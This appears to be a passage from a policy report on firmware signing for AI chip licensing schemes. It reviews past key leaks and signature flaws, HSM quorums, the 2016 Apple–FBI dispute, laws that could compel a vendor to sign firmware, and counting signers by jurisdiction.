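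Lapsus$ also published two of NVIDIA's code-signing certificates, which are different from a firmware signing key. Windows checks a driver's certificate on the host computer to identify the company that published the driver, and traces the certificate back to an outside certificate authority. Secure boot relies on the vendor's own public key, with no outside authority involved. A thief with a driver certificate may be able to run malicious code in the most privileged part of Windows, but the certificate does not by itself make a GPU accept forged firmware.

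Criminals could still use the certificates, which had expired in 2014 and 2018, because Windows makes an exception for drivers so that old hardware keeps working. ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022) reported that the first malware signed with them appeared one day after the leak. Windows also exempted certificates created before 29 July 2015 from a stricter rule, and one of NVIDIA's met that deadline by two days.

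The certificate authority could revoke the certificates, but Microsoft then had to distribute the revocation to Windows computers, and ThreatDown suspected that Microsoft would hesitate because this could also block genuine NVIDIA drivers. The authority revoked at least one certificate, but criminals kept using it. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* (2022) describes a malicious driver that carried the revoked certificate and surfaced on 20 September, almost seven months after the theft. Sophos linked the driver to the group behind the Cuba ransomware.

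An AI chip vendor whose firmware key was stolen would face a harsher version of Microsoft's dilemma. If it revoked the key, any chip still running firmware signed with that key would fail to start until its owner installed replacement firmware. Until it revoked the key, chips would keep accepting firmware signed by the thief.

No public evidence shows that anyone has stolen a firmware signing key for an AI accelerator from NVIDIA or any other company. The Lapsus$ demand is a hint that the group did not have a signing key for NVIDIA's graphics cards, since with one it would not have needed NVIDIA to publish the update. A TechPowerUp forum user who looked through the leaked files found a firmware signing program but doubted that the keys were there. This is thin evidence, because the user admitted to not looking very closely.

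The lack of other reported thefts is only mildly reassuring. Lapsus$ publicized its theft because it wanted concessions, but a smuggler or intelligence service that wanted to run unlicensed chips would have every reason to keep a theft secret, and the vendor might not know about it.

Who the thieves were is a better guide to how hard the theft was. Bloomberg Law's *Teenagers Convicted of Uber and Nvidia Lapsus$ UK Hacks* (2023) reported that in August 2023 a London jury found two teenagers responsible for several Lapsus$ attacks, including the one on NVIDIA. They were 17 and 18 by then, so both were under 18 at the time of the theft. The older one was not technically convicted. According to LBC's *Jury finds teenager responsible for computer hacking spree* (2023), psychiatrists had judged him unfit to stand trial, and the jury decided only whether he had committed the acts.

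### Keys that a machine cannot forget

Thieves have stolen firmware signing keys from makers of ordinary computers. In March 2023, the ransomware group Money Message attacked MSI, which makes motherboards and gaming PCs, took some of its source code and demanded $4 million. MSI did not pay, and the group began publishing the stolen files, according to Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*. Binarly, a firmware security company, searched the files and found two kinds of private key.

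The MSI leak exposed two kinds of signing key. The first shows that a firmware update came from MSI, and the leak included these keys for 57 products. The second belongs to Intel Boot Guard, a feature of many Intel-based computers that checks the firmware before the main processor runs any of it. Duo's *Intel BootGuard Firmware Signing Keys Found in MSI Data Leak* described losing both as potentially far worse than losing only the first, because Boot Guard would otherwise catch forged firmware. Early reports counted 116 products with exposed Boot Guard keys, and Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) put the number at 166 that July.

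Boot Guard checks firmware through a chain of signatures. The computer's manufacturer burns a hash of its public key into fuses in the chipset. The matching private key signs a small file containing the hash of a second public key, whose private key signs another file containing the hash of the first block of firmware. At start-up the machine checks each link and refuses to continue if one fails. Anyone with both private keys can produce a false image that passes every check. Independent researchers did so on an MSI machine, as Binarly's *Dissecting Intel's Explanation of Key Usage in Integrated Firmware Images (IFWI)* recounts.

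The fuses prevent both intruders and the manufacturer from replacing the manufacturer's key, so this chain is hard to attack but impossible to repair after a leak. Binarly (2025) gave this as the reason why machines are still vulnerable to leaks from years earlier. Those machines will remain vulnerable until they are taken out of use. MSI could only urge customers to download firmware from its official website, which would not stop an owner who wanted to install forged firmware.

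Chip designers can avoid this problem by building in key revocation, as NVIDIA did for the H100. But a chip can hold only a limited number of spare keys, and if the vendor stores all its private keys in one place, a thief who gets in could steal the spares too.

Binarly examined every firmware image on MSI's website and concluded that the intruders had not planted malicious code in any of them, so the lasting harm came from the stolen keys.

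An earlier leak, in September 2022 from LCFC, a manufacturer for Lenovo, also exposed Boot Guard keys. Binarly later found one of those keys in machines from Intel and Supermicro, and suspected that Intel had been generating keys for computer makers. One company's breach can therefore compromise another company's products, much as a flaw in a single HSM model could expose several licensors.

In March 2025 the same kind of key leaked, apparently through carelessness. Binarly (2025) received a report that a firmware update package from the laptop maker Clevo contained Boot Guard private keys, along with user manuals and internal tools.

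The MSI files also held a key that signs tokens to unlock a debugging mode, in which an engineer can control the code that parts of the machine run. Binarly found the same key in leaked ASUS code and traced it to devices from HP, Lenovo and others, but thought it might be left over from pre-production work. Someone who can unlock debugging on an AI chip might be able to bypass the licence check without signing any firmware. If so, they belong in the formula for the effective threshold, though they are easy to leave out of a list of signers.

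### A test key in finished computers

Binarly named its 2024 finding PKfail after the platform key, the master key of the Secure Boot system on PCs. Nobody had to break into a computer maker to get the key. Anyone who has its private half and privileged access to a machine can rewrite the lists of software that the machine is allowed or forbidden to load at start-up.

American Megatrends International (AMI), which supplies start-up firmware to computer makers, generated a test platform key, apparently included it as an example in the code it gave them, and expected them to replace it. Binarly's *PKfail* reported that hundreds of products had reached customers with the test key still in place. The certificates carried the words "DO NOT TRUST", according to TechSpot, and the private half of one key had leaked on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2022.

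The count of affected machines grew as people looked for more. Security Boulevard's *PKfail* (2024) reported 813 affected products in July, and a later report carried by CCStartup listed 972 device models, about 490 of which used the key from GitHub. Of the 10,095 firmware images that the public uploaded to Binarly's checking service, 791 (about 8%) contained an untrusted key. Candid.Technology reported that the oldest affected firmware dated from May 2012 and the newest from June 2024, so the mistake drew little attention for twelve years.

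Unlike a Boot Guard hash, a platform key can be changed after sale. Binarly notified CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, on 17 April 2024 and published its findings on 24 July. Some vendors then released firmware with a new key, and CERT/CC pointed users to a tool from Microsoft and its partners that replaces the key directly. BeyondMachines' *Binarly warns of vulnerability allowing hackers with physical access to devices* cautioned that nobody knew how many customers had installed the new firmware. Intel's *PKFail* (2024) stated that all Intel products on Binarly's list were out of support and would get no updates.

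A vendor may guard its official signing key perfectly and still ship chips that trust another key left over from testing. Inspecting the vendor's key storage would not reveal this, so a licensor would need to read the list of trusted keys out of finished chips, preferably ones bought on the open market.

### A weak signature check at AMD

Google researchers found a way past AMD's signature check without stealing a key. AMD's processors run microcode, a layer of instructions beneath ordinary programs, and AMD signs each microcode update so that its chips will reject updates from anyone else. The check first reduces the update to a hash. AMD used a function called CMAC for this, according to the security mailing list Openwall (2025).

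CMAC lets two parties who share a secret key confirm that a message came from one of them. It is sound for that purpose, but once outsiders know the key, it doesn't guarantee that different files will have different hashes, and signatures depend on that guarantee. AMD had used the same key in every generation since its first Zen processors, and TechSpot reported that the key was an example printed in documentation from NIST, the US standards institute. Alexander argued in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* that people made too much of this last detail, because the researchers had the key before they realised where it came from. Any other fixed key would have led to the same result, since the underlying fault was the choice of CMAC.

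The researchers reported the flaw, known as EntrySign, on 25 September 2024, and AMD had a fix about two and a half months later (3DTested, *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen 4*). The news leaked in January 2025, when the computer maker Asus mentioned the fix on an update page. AMD and Google disclosed the flaw jointly in February, and Google released full details and tools on 5 March. The flaw was then known to affect Zen 1 to Zen 4. AMD (2025) added Zen 5 on 7 April.

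Computer makers had to build AMD's fix into their own firmware and customers had to install the updated firmware, since an operating system update alone does not fully fix the vulnerability, according to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026). AMD dated its fix for some embedded processors to December 2024 but set a target of May 2025 for another line. Binarly (2025) warned that attackers could exploit a gap to return systems to a vulnerable state.

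To use the flaw, an attacker needs administrator rights on the machine, which are hard for an outsider to get but which the owner already has. This matters for SEV, AMD's technology for shielding a customer's software from whoever runs the server. AMD lists SEV among the affected features.

The flaw in AMD's chips was in the function that checked signatures. Nobody had stolen a signing key, so revoking one would not have helped. Splitting the key among five companies would not have helped either if the chip still checked their signatures with the same function. Anyone who finds a flaw like this can run their own code on that chip without any signer's approval, however many signers the scheme requires.

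### Hardware security modules and quorums

The standard advice after such incidents is to keep keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), and Security Boulevard relayed it to the makers of the machines affected by PKfail. An HSM generates the private key internally and never releases it in readable form. A build engineer sends it the hash of a finished image and gets back a signature. If MSI had kept its keys this way, thieves could not have obtained them even by copying all of its source code.

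The protection varies a good deal across the cases above.

| Case | What went wrong | Reach | Could anyone block the bad key or image? | Would an HSM have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining limiter, 2021 | NVIDIA signed a driver that removed the limit | RTX 3060 cards sold before mid-May 2021 | Only on new cards, after two months | No |
| NVIDIA theft, 2022 | Thieves published two expired driver certificates | Windows computers that still accepted them | Yes, through revocation and Windows updates | Yes |
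| MSI leak, 2023 | Thieves published firmware and Boot Guard keys | 57 products and 116 to 166 products | Not the Boot Guard keys | Yes |
| PKfail, 2024 | Computer makers kept a test key | 813 to 972 products | Yes, if owners updated | Only with new keys |
| AMD microcode, disclosed 2025 | The signature check used an unsuitable function | Zen generations one to five | Yes, through firmware updates | No |

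An HSM stops an intruder from copying the key, but an intruder who takes over a computer that is allowed to send it requests can still obtain signatures until someone cuts the connection. This is much better than a stolen key when the intruder is signing ordinary malware, because the company can stop the abuse. Cutting the connection may come too late to protect a licence check, however, because a single image signed in the meantime could free every chip of that model from the check.

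Companies can require a quorum of their own staff, an *m*-of-*n* rule, to sign firmware. The HSM might activate the signing key only after three of seven employees have inserted their smart cards and entered their codes. Someone who steals one card then can't sign anything, and an employee who wants to sign a false image has to recruit two colleagues, either of whom might report the attempt. The HSM can also log each signature, so that an auditor could compare the number of signatures with the number of official releases.

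A quorum may protect the signing key but not the images signed with it. Asking three people to approve every test build would be tedious, so a company may be tempted to require a quorum only when it creates, backs up or activates the key, and then let an automated system sign releases. Even a quorum for each image depends on the cardholders knowing what they are approving, since the HSM receives only a hash. If staff had approved NVIDIA's driver 470.05 in good faith, miners could still have used it.

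Like Ledger's use of several signers, these controls do not restrain the company. The administrators who set the rule can lower the threshold from three of seven to one, or create a new key under a looser rule if the chips will accept it.

Outsiders cannot tell whether a vendor enforces an in-house quorum. An image approved by three employees carries the same kind of signature as one approved only by a build server, and the chip checks both against the same public key. A licensor would have to trust the vendor's description of its procedures or send auditors, who would see only what happened during their visits. An in-house quorum lowers the chance that a vendor's key is lost or misused by a single insider, but it does not raise the number of independent parties whose approval the chip requires.

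### AI and the risk of theft

AI systems in 2026 can do much of the work of a skilled intruder, and they can try many routes at once. Several of the cases above involved work that suits them. Binarly found MSI's keys by searching a large dump of files, and Google's researchers found AMD's flaw by studying how a signature check was built. An AI system also needs little ingenuity to match published flaws to the companies that have not fixed them. In 2023 Binarly estimated that about a fifth of firmware updates contained at least two or three flaws that were already public.

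Attackers can use AI to find weaknesses in the build servers, staff accounts and debugging tools that can get something signed. They could also use it on the HSM's own firmware, where Ledger's researchers found their flaws by hand. Defenders can use the same systems to find these weaknesses first, and a large chip company can afford to. AI does not weaken the mathematics of signatures, and a key inside a well-made HSM stays as hard to copy as before.

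If AI doubled the 2% yearly risk assumed in the earlier example, a lone vendor key would have a 4% chance of failing each year, and a 3-of-5 rule about 0.06%. The risk for the 3-of-5 rule would be almost eight times higher than before, but the vendor's key would still be by far the weaker point. AI may also make keys fail together more often, since an attacker could use a flaw in shared equipment against several licensors at about the same time.

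The speed of misuse and repair may matter as much as the number of thefts. Criminals signed malware with NVIDIA's certificates within a day of the leak in 2022, before AI could have helped them much. Repairs took around two months for new RTX 3060 cards and at least that long for AMD's processors. Much of the delay came after the vendor had a fix, while other companies built it into their products and owners installed it. AI can help a vendor write the fix sooner, but those later steps would still take time.

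## Governments ordering a chip maker to sign

A government can get a chip to accept altered firmware without stealing the vendor's signing key if it can order the vendor to sign the firmware. In the best-documented attempt to compel a signature, a US court told Apple in February 2016 to write and sign software that would weaken the lock on one iPhone. Apple refused, and over the next six weeks the company and the Department of Justice argued in public filings about what a government may demand of a company whose devices run only the software it signs.

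### The software the FBI wanted

Syed Rizwan Farook took part in a terrorist attack that killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, and died the same day. The FBI recovered his iPhone 5c, which belonged to his employer, the county government. The county consented to a search and a judge issued a warrant, but the FBI did not have the passcode. Guessing was risky because the phone might erase its data after too many wrong attempts.

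On 16 February, Judge Sheri Pym of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California signed the *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016). It required Apple to disable the auto-erase function, let the FBI submit passcodes electronically, and remove any delay the software added between attempts. A computer could then try all 10,000 possible four-digit passcodes.

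The order also suggested that Apple supply a signed software image that would load into the phone's working memory and leave the stored operating system and user data unchanged. Apple would code the image with the phone's unique identifier so that it would run only on that phone. The FBI could load it at a government site, or Apple could keep the phone at its own offices and let agents test passcodes remotely. Apple had five business days to object that the work would be unreasonably burdensome.

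The FBI needed Apple because iPhones reject software without Apple's signature. The iPhone's passcode limits were roughly like a licence check on an AI chip would be, since both are rules in the vendor's own code, which the vendor can replace. Apple had tried to avoid this position. When it released iOS 8, an iPhone operating system, it told customers that it could no longer bypass their passcodes and so could not answer warrants for data on their phones. But it could still sign an operating system with weaker passcode limits, just as Ledger could sign firmware that released a customer's recovery phrase.

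### The limit to one phone

Apple and the government disagreed about whether software made for one phone could be used on others. The U.S. Attorney for the Central District of California argued that it could not in the *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (10 March 2016). When an iPhone installs an operating system, Apple's server adds that phone's unique identifier to the software before signing it. Changing the identifier to match another phone would invalidate the signature, so a thief who stole the FBI's version from Apple could use it only on Farook's phone.

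Apple (2016) replied five days later with a statement from one of its engineers, Erik Neuenschwander. Apple builds a single operating system for all phones of a given model and personalises the signature at installation. He estimated that once the weakened version existed, Apple or an intruder with enough access would need only minutes to prepare it for another phone of the same model.

Tying firmware to one device's identifier stops people who cannot obtain Apple's signature from using it on other devices, but it does not restrict Apple or anyone who can make Apple sign. A chip vendor could likewise tie a firmware image without a licence check to a single chip. If a government then asked for the same image for 10,000 chips in a data centre, an automated signing system could produce the other 9,999 with little extra work. Other chips would still reject a stolen copy of an image, so the limit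 is useful against leaks, but the signer can sign the image for more chips at will.

Apple expected more requests. James Comey, then the FBI's director, had told Congress that he would "of course" return to the courts in future cases, and the Manhattan district attorney had spoken of thousands of phones. The prosecutors answered that the court should weigh the burden of the order it was considering and leave any later orders to the judges who would hear those cases.

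### The arguments over the All Writs Act

The court had relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to their work and consistent with established legal principles. In 1977, the Supreme Court upheld an order against the New York Telephone Company in a case about recording the numbers dialled on telephone lines. It considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how much the order would burden it, and whether its help was needed.

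The prosecutors argued that Apple was closely connected to the case because its exclusive control of its signature kept it involved with every iPhone long after the sale. Apple pointed out that it did not own the phone and had no connection with the crime.

Apple and the prosecutors also disagreed about how burdensome the order would be. Apple had estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. Prosecutors pointed out that Apple had more than 100,000 employees and offered to pay. They also cited a 1980 appeals court decision that had required a telephone company to program twelve computers to trace calls. Apple responded that telephone companies already had the tracing tools and used them in their own business, and that the programming in a similar 1979 case took less than a minute. Apple said it would have to create something it had never built and considered too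 dangerous to build.

Apple also argued that Congress had already considered the question. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires telephone companies to make wiretaps possible, and the FBI had lobbied for years to extend it. *Apple Says FBI Seeks 'Dangerous Power'* (Hackett, 2016) reports that the company's first motion accused the FBI of seeking through the courts a power that Congress had withheld. Apple's lawyers added that forcing a company to write code violated its rights to free speech and due process. The prosecutors regarded the code as functional and any effect on speech as incidental.

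### A contrary ruling and no precedent

Thirteen days after the California order, a judge in New York rejected a similar request. Drug enforcement agents had seized an iPhone 5s from Jun Feng, who later pleaded guilty to a methamphetamine conspiracy. The phone ran iOS 7, and Apple already had tools to bypass its passcode, so the agents were asking for far less than the FBI had in California.

Orenstein (2016), in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc*, held that the All Writs Act did not authorise the order. He reasoned that the Act fills gaps in the courts' procedures, and that Congress had left no gap here because it had considered giving investigators this power and chosen not to. If courts could grant whatever Congress had failed to forbid, they would be making laws. He added that the government would also have failed on all three of the Supreme Court's factors. Feng had used his own phone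 for his crimes, whereas the telephone company in the 1977 case owned the lines that the criminals used and was a heavily regulated public utility.

The government renewed its request before a more senior judge, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc*. It withdrew the request in April 2016 after someone supplied the passcode.

The California case ended in a similar way. On 21 March, the day before the hearing, the government asked for a delay because an outside party might be able to open the phone. A week later it reported that it had the data and no longer needed Apple's help, according to Choi (2017). The next day Pym (2016), in *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order*, cancelled her original order and dismissed both sides' motions as moot. She never ruled on Apple's arguments. Other judges can follow Orenstein's reasoning,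 but neither case binds any other court.

### The threat to demand the key

The prosecutors raised another option in a footnote. The FBI could not alter the phone's software itself without Apple's source code and private signing key. The prosecutors had not asked for these because they thought Apple would find that request even less acceptable, but they said Apple could hand them over if it preferred, which might take less of its programmers' time. They cited a 2014 appeals court decision that upheld penalties against an email company for failing to follow an order that included surrendering its private encryption key. Apple treated the footnote as a threat and described the security consequences as catastrophic.

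For a chip licensing scheme, it would be much worse for the vendor to be forced to hand over its signing key than to be forced to sign one firmware image. If a government orders the vendor to sign an image, the vendor's staff can see what they are signing and perhaps challenge the order in court. A government that has the key can sign firmware without telling the vendor, for any chip that trusts the key and for as long as the chip does. An HSM that never releases its key would hinder a demand for a copy, but officials could demand the HSM and its access cards instead.

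The signing key alone might not have been enough. The government's own brief noted Apple's suggestion that the FBI did not know the software well enough to change it effectively. A licence check would probably be easier to change than a phone's passcode system, but a government would still need the vendor's source code or people who could work without it.

### How the three factors would apply to a chip vendor

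No public court decision deals with an order to sign firmware for an AI chip. A court can use the All Writs Act only to support a case already before it, such as the execution of a search warrant. A government that wanted to free its own data centres from an international licensing agreement would have no such case.

Smuggling would give a government a reason to order a chip maker to sign firmware. According to TRT World, US prosecutors have charged smuggling rings accused of trying to move more than $160 million worth of NVIDIA processors. A prosecutor who could not seize chips abroad might ask a court to make the chip maker sign a firmware image that locks them. The court would have to decide whether disabling a chip counts as seizing it. The smuggler would also have to install the image, which might happen if it came with a licence renewal.

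A chip vendor would also find it harder than Apple did to argue that an order was too burdensome. Apple would have had to create new software, while a chip vendor will probably keep a version without the licence check for its own engineers, as NVIDIA did with the mining limiter. Signing an existing build could take an afternoon. The telephone company's status as a regulated utility counted against it on closeness, and a vendor required by law to operate a licence check would resemble that company more than Apple did in 2016.

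The government's need for the vendor's help would depend on who signs firmware. If the vendor signs alone, no one else can provide a working image, so the government can easily show necessity. If three of five approvers must sign, an order against the vendor produces only one signature, and the court would have to reach two more approvers, who might be in other countries.

### Other powers to compel a vendor

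Several other laws could support a demand to sign firmware, though their drafters had other uses in mind.

| Law | Who makes the demand | Main test | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US All Writs Act (1789) | A federal court | It must support an existing case; closeness, burden and necessity | The court may first hear only the government, sometimes under seal |
| US Defense Production Act (1950) | The president or a delegated agency | The order must be necessary or appropriate for national defence | No general ban on disclosure; classified contracts carry their own |
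| UK Investigatory Powers Act (2016) | A minister, with a judicial commissioner's approval | Necessary and proportionate | The company may not reveal the notice without permission |
| Australia's Assistance and Access Act (2018) | For new capabilities, the attorney-general with the communications minister's approval | Reasonable, proportionate, practicable and technically feasible; no "systemic weakness" | Unauthorised disclosure is a crime |
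| China's National Intelligence Law (2017) | Intelligence agencies | A general duty to cooperate in accordance with law | Those who help must protect any secrets they learn |

The Defense Production Act lets the US president put the government's orders ahead of a company's other contracts. It also covers services, so officials might describe signing firmware as a service that national defence requires. A vendor could cite Commerce Department rules that let companies reject an order for something they don't supply. NVIDIA, for example, signs firmware for its own chips but does not sell signatures. Nobody has tested in court whether a signature for an altered image would count as a new service or as part of supplying the chip. The Act's main powers also lapse unless Congress periodically renews them.

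In Britain a minister can issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to help with surveillance warrants. A notice can require the company to remove encryption or other protection that it applied itself, and it can apply to companies abroad. In early 2025 newspapers reported that Apple had received a notice requiring access to encrypted iCloud backups, including those of users outside Britain. Apple could not discuss the notice, but in February it stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to British customers. It also brought a legal challenge. The government tried to keep the case entirely secret, but in April the tribunal refused to hide its existence. US officials announced in August that Britain had dropped its demand, but in October newspapers reported a new notice limited to British users.

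These notices apply to telecommunications operators. Apple fits that description more easily than a chip designer does because it runs messaging and backup services, but the definition is broad and NVIDIA also runs cloud services. The purpose of the notices may be a greater obstacle, because British ministers could not easily argue that getting around chip licensing would help with a surveillance warrant.

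Australia's Act covers more kinds of company, including some that supply components or update software for use in Australia. It bars the government from making a company build in a systemic weakness, meaning one that affects a whole class of technology. A weakness aimed at equipment connected with a particular person does not count as systemic. A firmware image that removed the licence check from every chip of one model would probably count as systemic, while an image tied to one company's chips might not. The ban applies to weaknesses in forms of electronic protection, such as encryption and authentication, so a court would also have to decide whether a licence check is one.

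China's intelligence law requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and its text has no equivalent of the American burden test. China's cybersecurity law also requires network operators to give technical help to the security services. These laws matter most for Chinese chip designers such as Huawei. They could also affect a foreign vendor through its Chinese subsidiary or staff, particularly if someone in China could send firmware images to the signing system. An international licensing agreement that covered Chinese chips would have to assume that the Chinese state could obtain Huawei's signature.

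Because of the secrecy rules, a lack of public cases is poor evidence that governments have made no such demands. Orenstein noted that until October 2015 the government had always pursued its All Writs Act requests out of public view. He learned of the dozen pending disputes only because he asked Apple for a list. A government could use a secretly signed image without any licensor noticing, unless the chips accepted only images that appeared in a public log.

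### Pressure without an order

Governments can get much of what they want without a court. Apple cooperated with little resistance for years before 2016. Orenstein counted at least 70 cases in which the government had obtained its help with locked devices, and Apple gave agents wording for the orders it wanted. The U.S. Attorney recorded that Apple had never objected or asked for payment. Apple's view of its interests changed between those cases and its refusal, although the law did not. A rule that depends on a vendor's willingness to refuse can therefore become weaker or stronger whenever the vendor's management changes its mind.

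Export permission gives the US government strong leverage over chip vendors. In 2025 NVIDIA estimated that a halt in sales of the H20, a chip it makes for China under US export rules, cut its revenue forecast by roughly $8 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The company needed a government waiver to resume sales. An official who controls that permission can ask for a favour without citing a statute, which leaves the company with nothing to appeal against.

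NVIDIA's recent conduct shows that a vendor can change how it controls its products under political pressure that no judge reviews. It announced that it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some foreign cloud firms in the same week that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer lawmakers' questions about smuggled chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that NVIDIA also promised to check customers' sites after delivery and appointed a chief compliance officer who reports to Huang and the board. The company presented these steps as work with Congress and the administration. None of them involved a demand to change a chip's firmware, and many people would welcome them.

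A defence ministry that buys thousands of chips could also use the purchase contract to require firmware without a licence check, especially if an agreement exempts military computers. The vendor would sign that firmware openly and legally, and a leaked copy might run on civilian chips too.

A state can also buy shares in the chip maker. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel, which designs AI chips. The agreement gave the government no board seat and so no power to instruct Intel's engineers. Even so, managers may hesitate to refuse a request from a large shareholder that also sets export rules and buys the company's products. A state with a majority stake could choose managers who would comply.

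A vendor may agree with the government's aim. If its executives thought that an international limit on AI computing endangered their country, they might sign firmware that evaded the limit and consider it patriotic. The legal tests above protect a company that wants to resist, so they would not help foreign licensors in this case.

### China's questions about the H20

Chinese officials raised the opposite fear, that the United States might already be able to control chips in China. At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA's representatives over suspected backdoors in the H20 that might track the chip's location or let someone shut it down remotely. The US government had recently decided to let NVIDIA resume H20 sales, and American legislators were proposing that exported chips verify their location.

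NVIDIA replied in a blog post in English and Chinese by David Reber Jr., its chief security officer. Tom's Hardware quotes its closing lines, including "There are no back doors in Nvidia chips. No kill switches. No spyware." No public evidence contradicts him. But like Ledger's spokesperson, Reber was describing what his company had built, and NVIDIA could still sign an image that locks the H20 if the chip accepts updates signed by NVIDIA alone. The owner would have to install that image, so the threat is much weaker than a hidden switch that could be triggered remotely. Chinese licensors in a joint scheme would have good reason to ask about future images as well as current ones.

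Reber also opposed adding such controls in the future. He called kill switches and built-in backdoors a gift to hackers and hostile actors, and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. He thought hard-coded controls with a single point of failure were always a bad idea, and preferred several layers of protection, independent testing and the user's consent.

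A remote switch that one key could operate would be a target for intelligence services and extortion groups. Anyone who stole the key could disable chips that hospitals and banks depend on, as well as those used by AI companies. The MSI leak shows how long the damage can last when chips cannot replace a compromised key.

The argument is weaker against an offline licence. The chip does not accept shutdown commands, so an intruder cannot stop it by sending one. An intruder with enough licensors' keys could forge licences, which would keep chips running when they should stop. To stop chips that should run, an intruder would have to prevent licensors from issuing new licences until the old ones ran out, or get harmful firmware installed. Harmful firmware is already a danger on any chip that accepts updates from a single signer, with or without a licence check. An *m*-of-*n* rule is meant to remove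 the single point of failure that Reber criticises.

His historical example, the Clipper Chip, also gives mixed support to NVIDIA's warning. The chip was a US government encryption device, announced in 1993, that gave officials a way to decrypt its users' calls. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could get around the part of the design that made this possible. The flaw let users escape the government's control but did not expose their conversations to criminals. A licence check might fail in the same way, helping the people it was supposed to restrain. That is a serious objection, but it concerns whether the control works, while NVIDIA's warning was about customers' safety.

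The Clipper design also split each chip's decryption key between two agencies, one in the Treasury and one in the Commerce Department, so that neither could decrypt a call alone. Because both agencies answered to the same president, the split did not protect foreign buyers from the US government.

NVIDIA has a commercial reason to oppose controls, since they could reduce its sales abroad. Its mining limiter also restricted customers without asking them. The limiter was less dangerous than a switch that stops the whole chip, but it shows that NVIDIA's objection depends on what a control does and who operates it.

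### Counting signers by jurisdiction

When the threat is a government, all the parties that one government can command should count as one party toward the effective threshold. Suppose that a chip accepts new firmware only with signatures from three of five approvers, and that government A can command three of them. Government A can order all three to sign, which gives it sole control over firmware approval.

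| Approvers under each government | Rule | Governments needed to approve an image | Governments needed to block one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1 | 3 of 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 4 of 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 3 of 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 4 of 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |

Raising the rule to 4-of-5 stops government A from approving an image alone, but A can still block every update, including security fixes, because any two refusals are enough. If *c* is the largest number of approvers under any one government, no government can either approve or block alone only when

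*c* < *m* ≤ *n* − *c*

With five approvers and *c* = 3, no value of *m* satisfies this. With *c* = 2, only *m* = 3 does. With seven approvers and at most two under each government, *m* can be 3, 4 or 5.

In the earlier worked example, theft alone had about a 0.008% chance a year of defeating a 3-of-5 rule. If there is also a 1% yearly chance that government A orders its three approvers to sign, the total rises to about 1.01%. Almost all of that risk comes from one government's decision, which better key storage would not affect.

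The security of a licensing scheme depends on how many governments it takes to sign firmware as well as how many it takes to issue a licence. With five licensors in five countries and a 3-of-5 rule, issuing a licence takes three governments. But if government A can command three of the five firmware approvers, it can bypass the licence alone. The effective threshold is then min(3, 1) = 1 government, and spreading the licensors across countries gives no added protection against A.

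Which governments can command an approver depends on more than where it is registered. Suppose the five approvers are an American chip vendor, an American auditor, an Irish security company with an American parent, a British agency and a Singaporean agency. The United States can command two based on registration, and three if a US court or agency can make the parent company instruct its Irish subsidiary. The location of the key, the nationality of the staff who use it and the company's dependence on US customers could also raise the count. The Irish company would also answer to the Irish government, so it may count towards both governments' totals.

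The approvers that close allies control may also need to be counted together. The United States, Britain and Australia already cooperate on intelligence and have laws that can require technical help in secret. If each could compel a different one of the five approvers, together they could meet a 3-of-5 rule that none could meet alone. A state outside that alliance would reasonably count them as one bloc and ask for a higher threshold, or for approvers in countries that none of the three could easily pressure.

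## Requiring several signatures on each firmware update

Approvers can restrain a vendor only if the chip counts their signatures and rejects firmware that has too few. Petrie and Aarne give short pseudocode for this check. Their design places a small second processor, which they call a guarantee processor, beside the AI chip to check that the chip follows agreed rules. The pseudocode is for checking the guarantee processor's firmware, but an AI chip could use the same logic for its own.

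An earlier memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), suggested multi-signatures for compliance firmware that several parties would renew through periodic updates. Who those parties should be is still an open question. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes options ranging from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states.

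### How a chip would count approvals

The algorithm takes as input the firmware image, a list of signatures labelled with the signers' names, a table of authorised signers with their public keys, and the number of signatures required. Petrie and Aarne call that number *k*, and it is the *m* in an *m*-of-*n* rule. The chip then follows these steps.

1. It computes a hash of the whole image with SHA-256, a standard hash function.
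2. It starts an empty list of valid signers.
3. It takes the first signature and looks up the name attached to it. If the name is not in the table, it skips the signature.
4. If that signer is already on the list, it skips the signature.
5. It checks the signature against the hash, using that signer's public key. If the check succeeds, it adds the signer to the list.
6. If the list now has *k* names, it accepts the image and ignores any remaining signatures. Otherwise it moves on to the next one.
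7. If the signatures run out first, it rejects the image.

Suppose a chip requires three of five approvers, A to E, and receives an image with six signatures.

| Signature | What the chip does | Valid signers so far |
|---|---|---|
| A | Counts it | 1 |
| X, who is not in the table | Skips it | 1 |
| A again | Skips it | 1 |
| B, for last month's image | Finds that it does not match the hash | 1 |
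| C | Counts it | 2 |
| D | Counts it and accepts the image | 3 |

If the chip did not skip repeats, A could get any image accepted by submitting one signature three times. The check for repeats compares names rather than keys, so if the table listed the same public key under two names, its holder would have two votes. Whoever writes the table must therefore make sure that every key is different.

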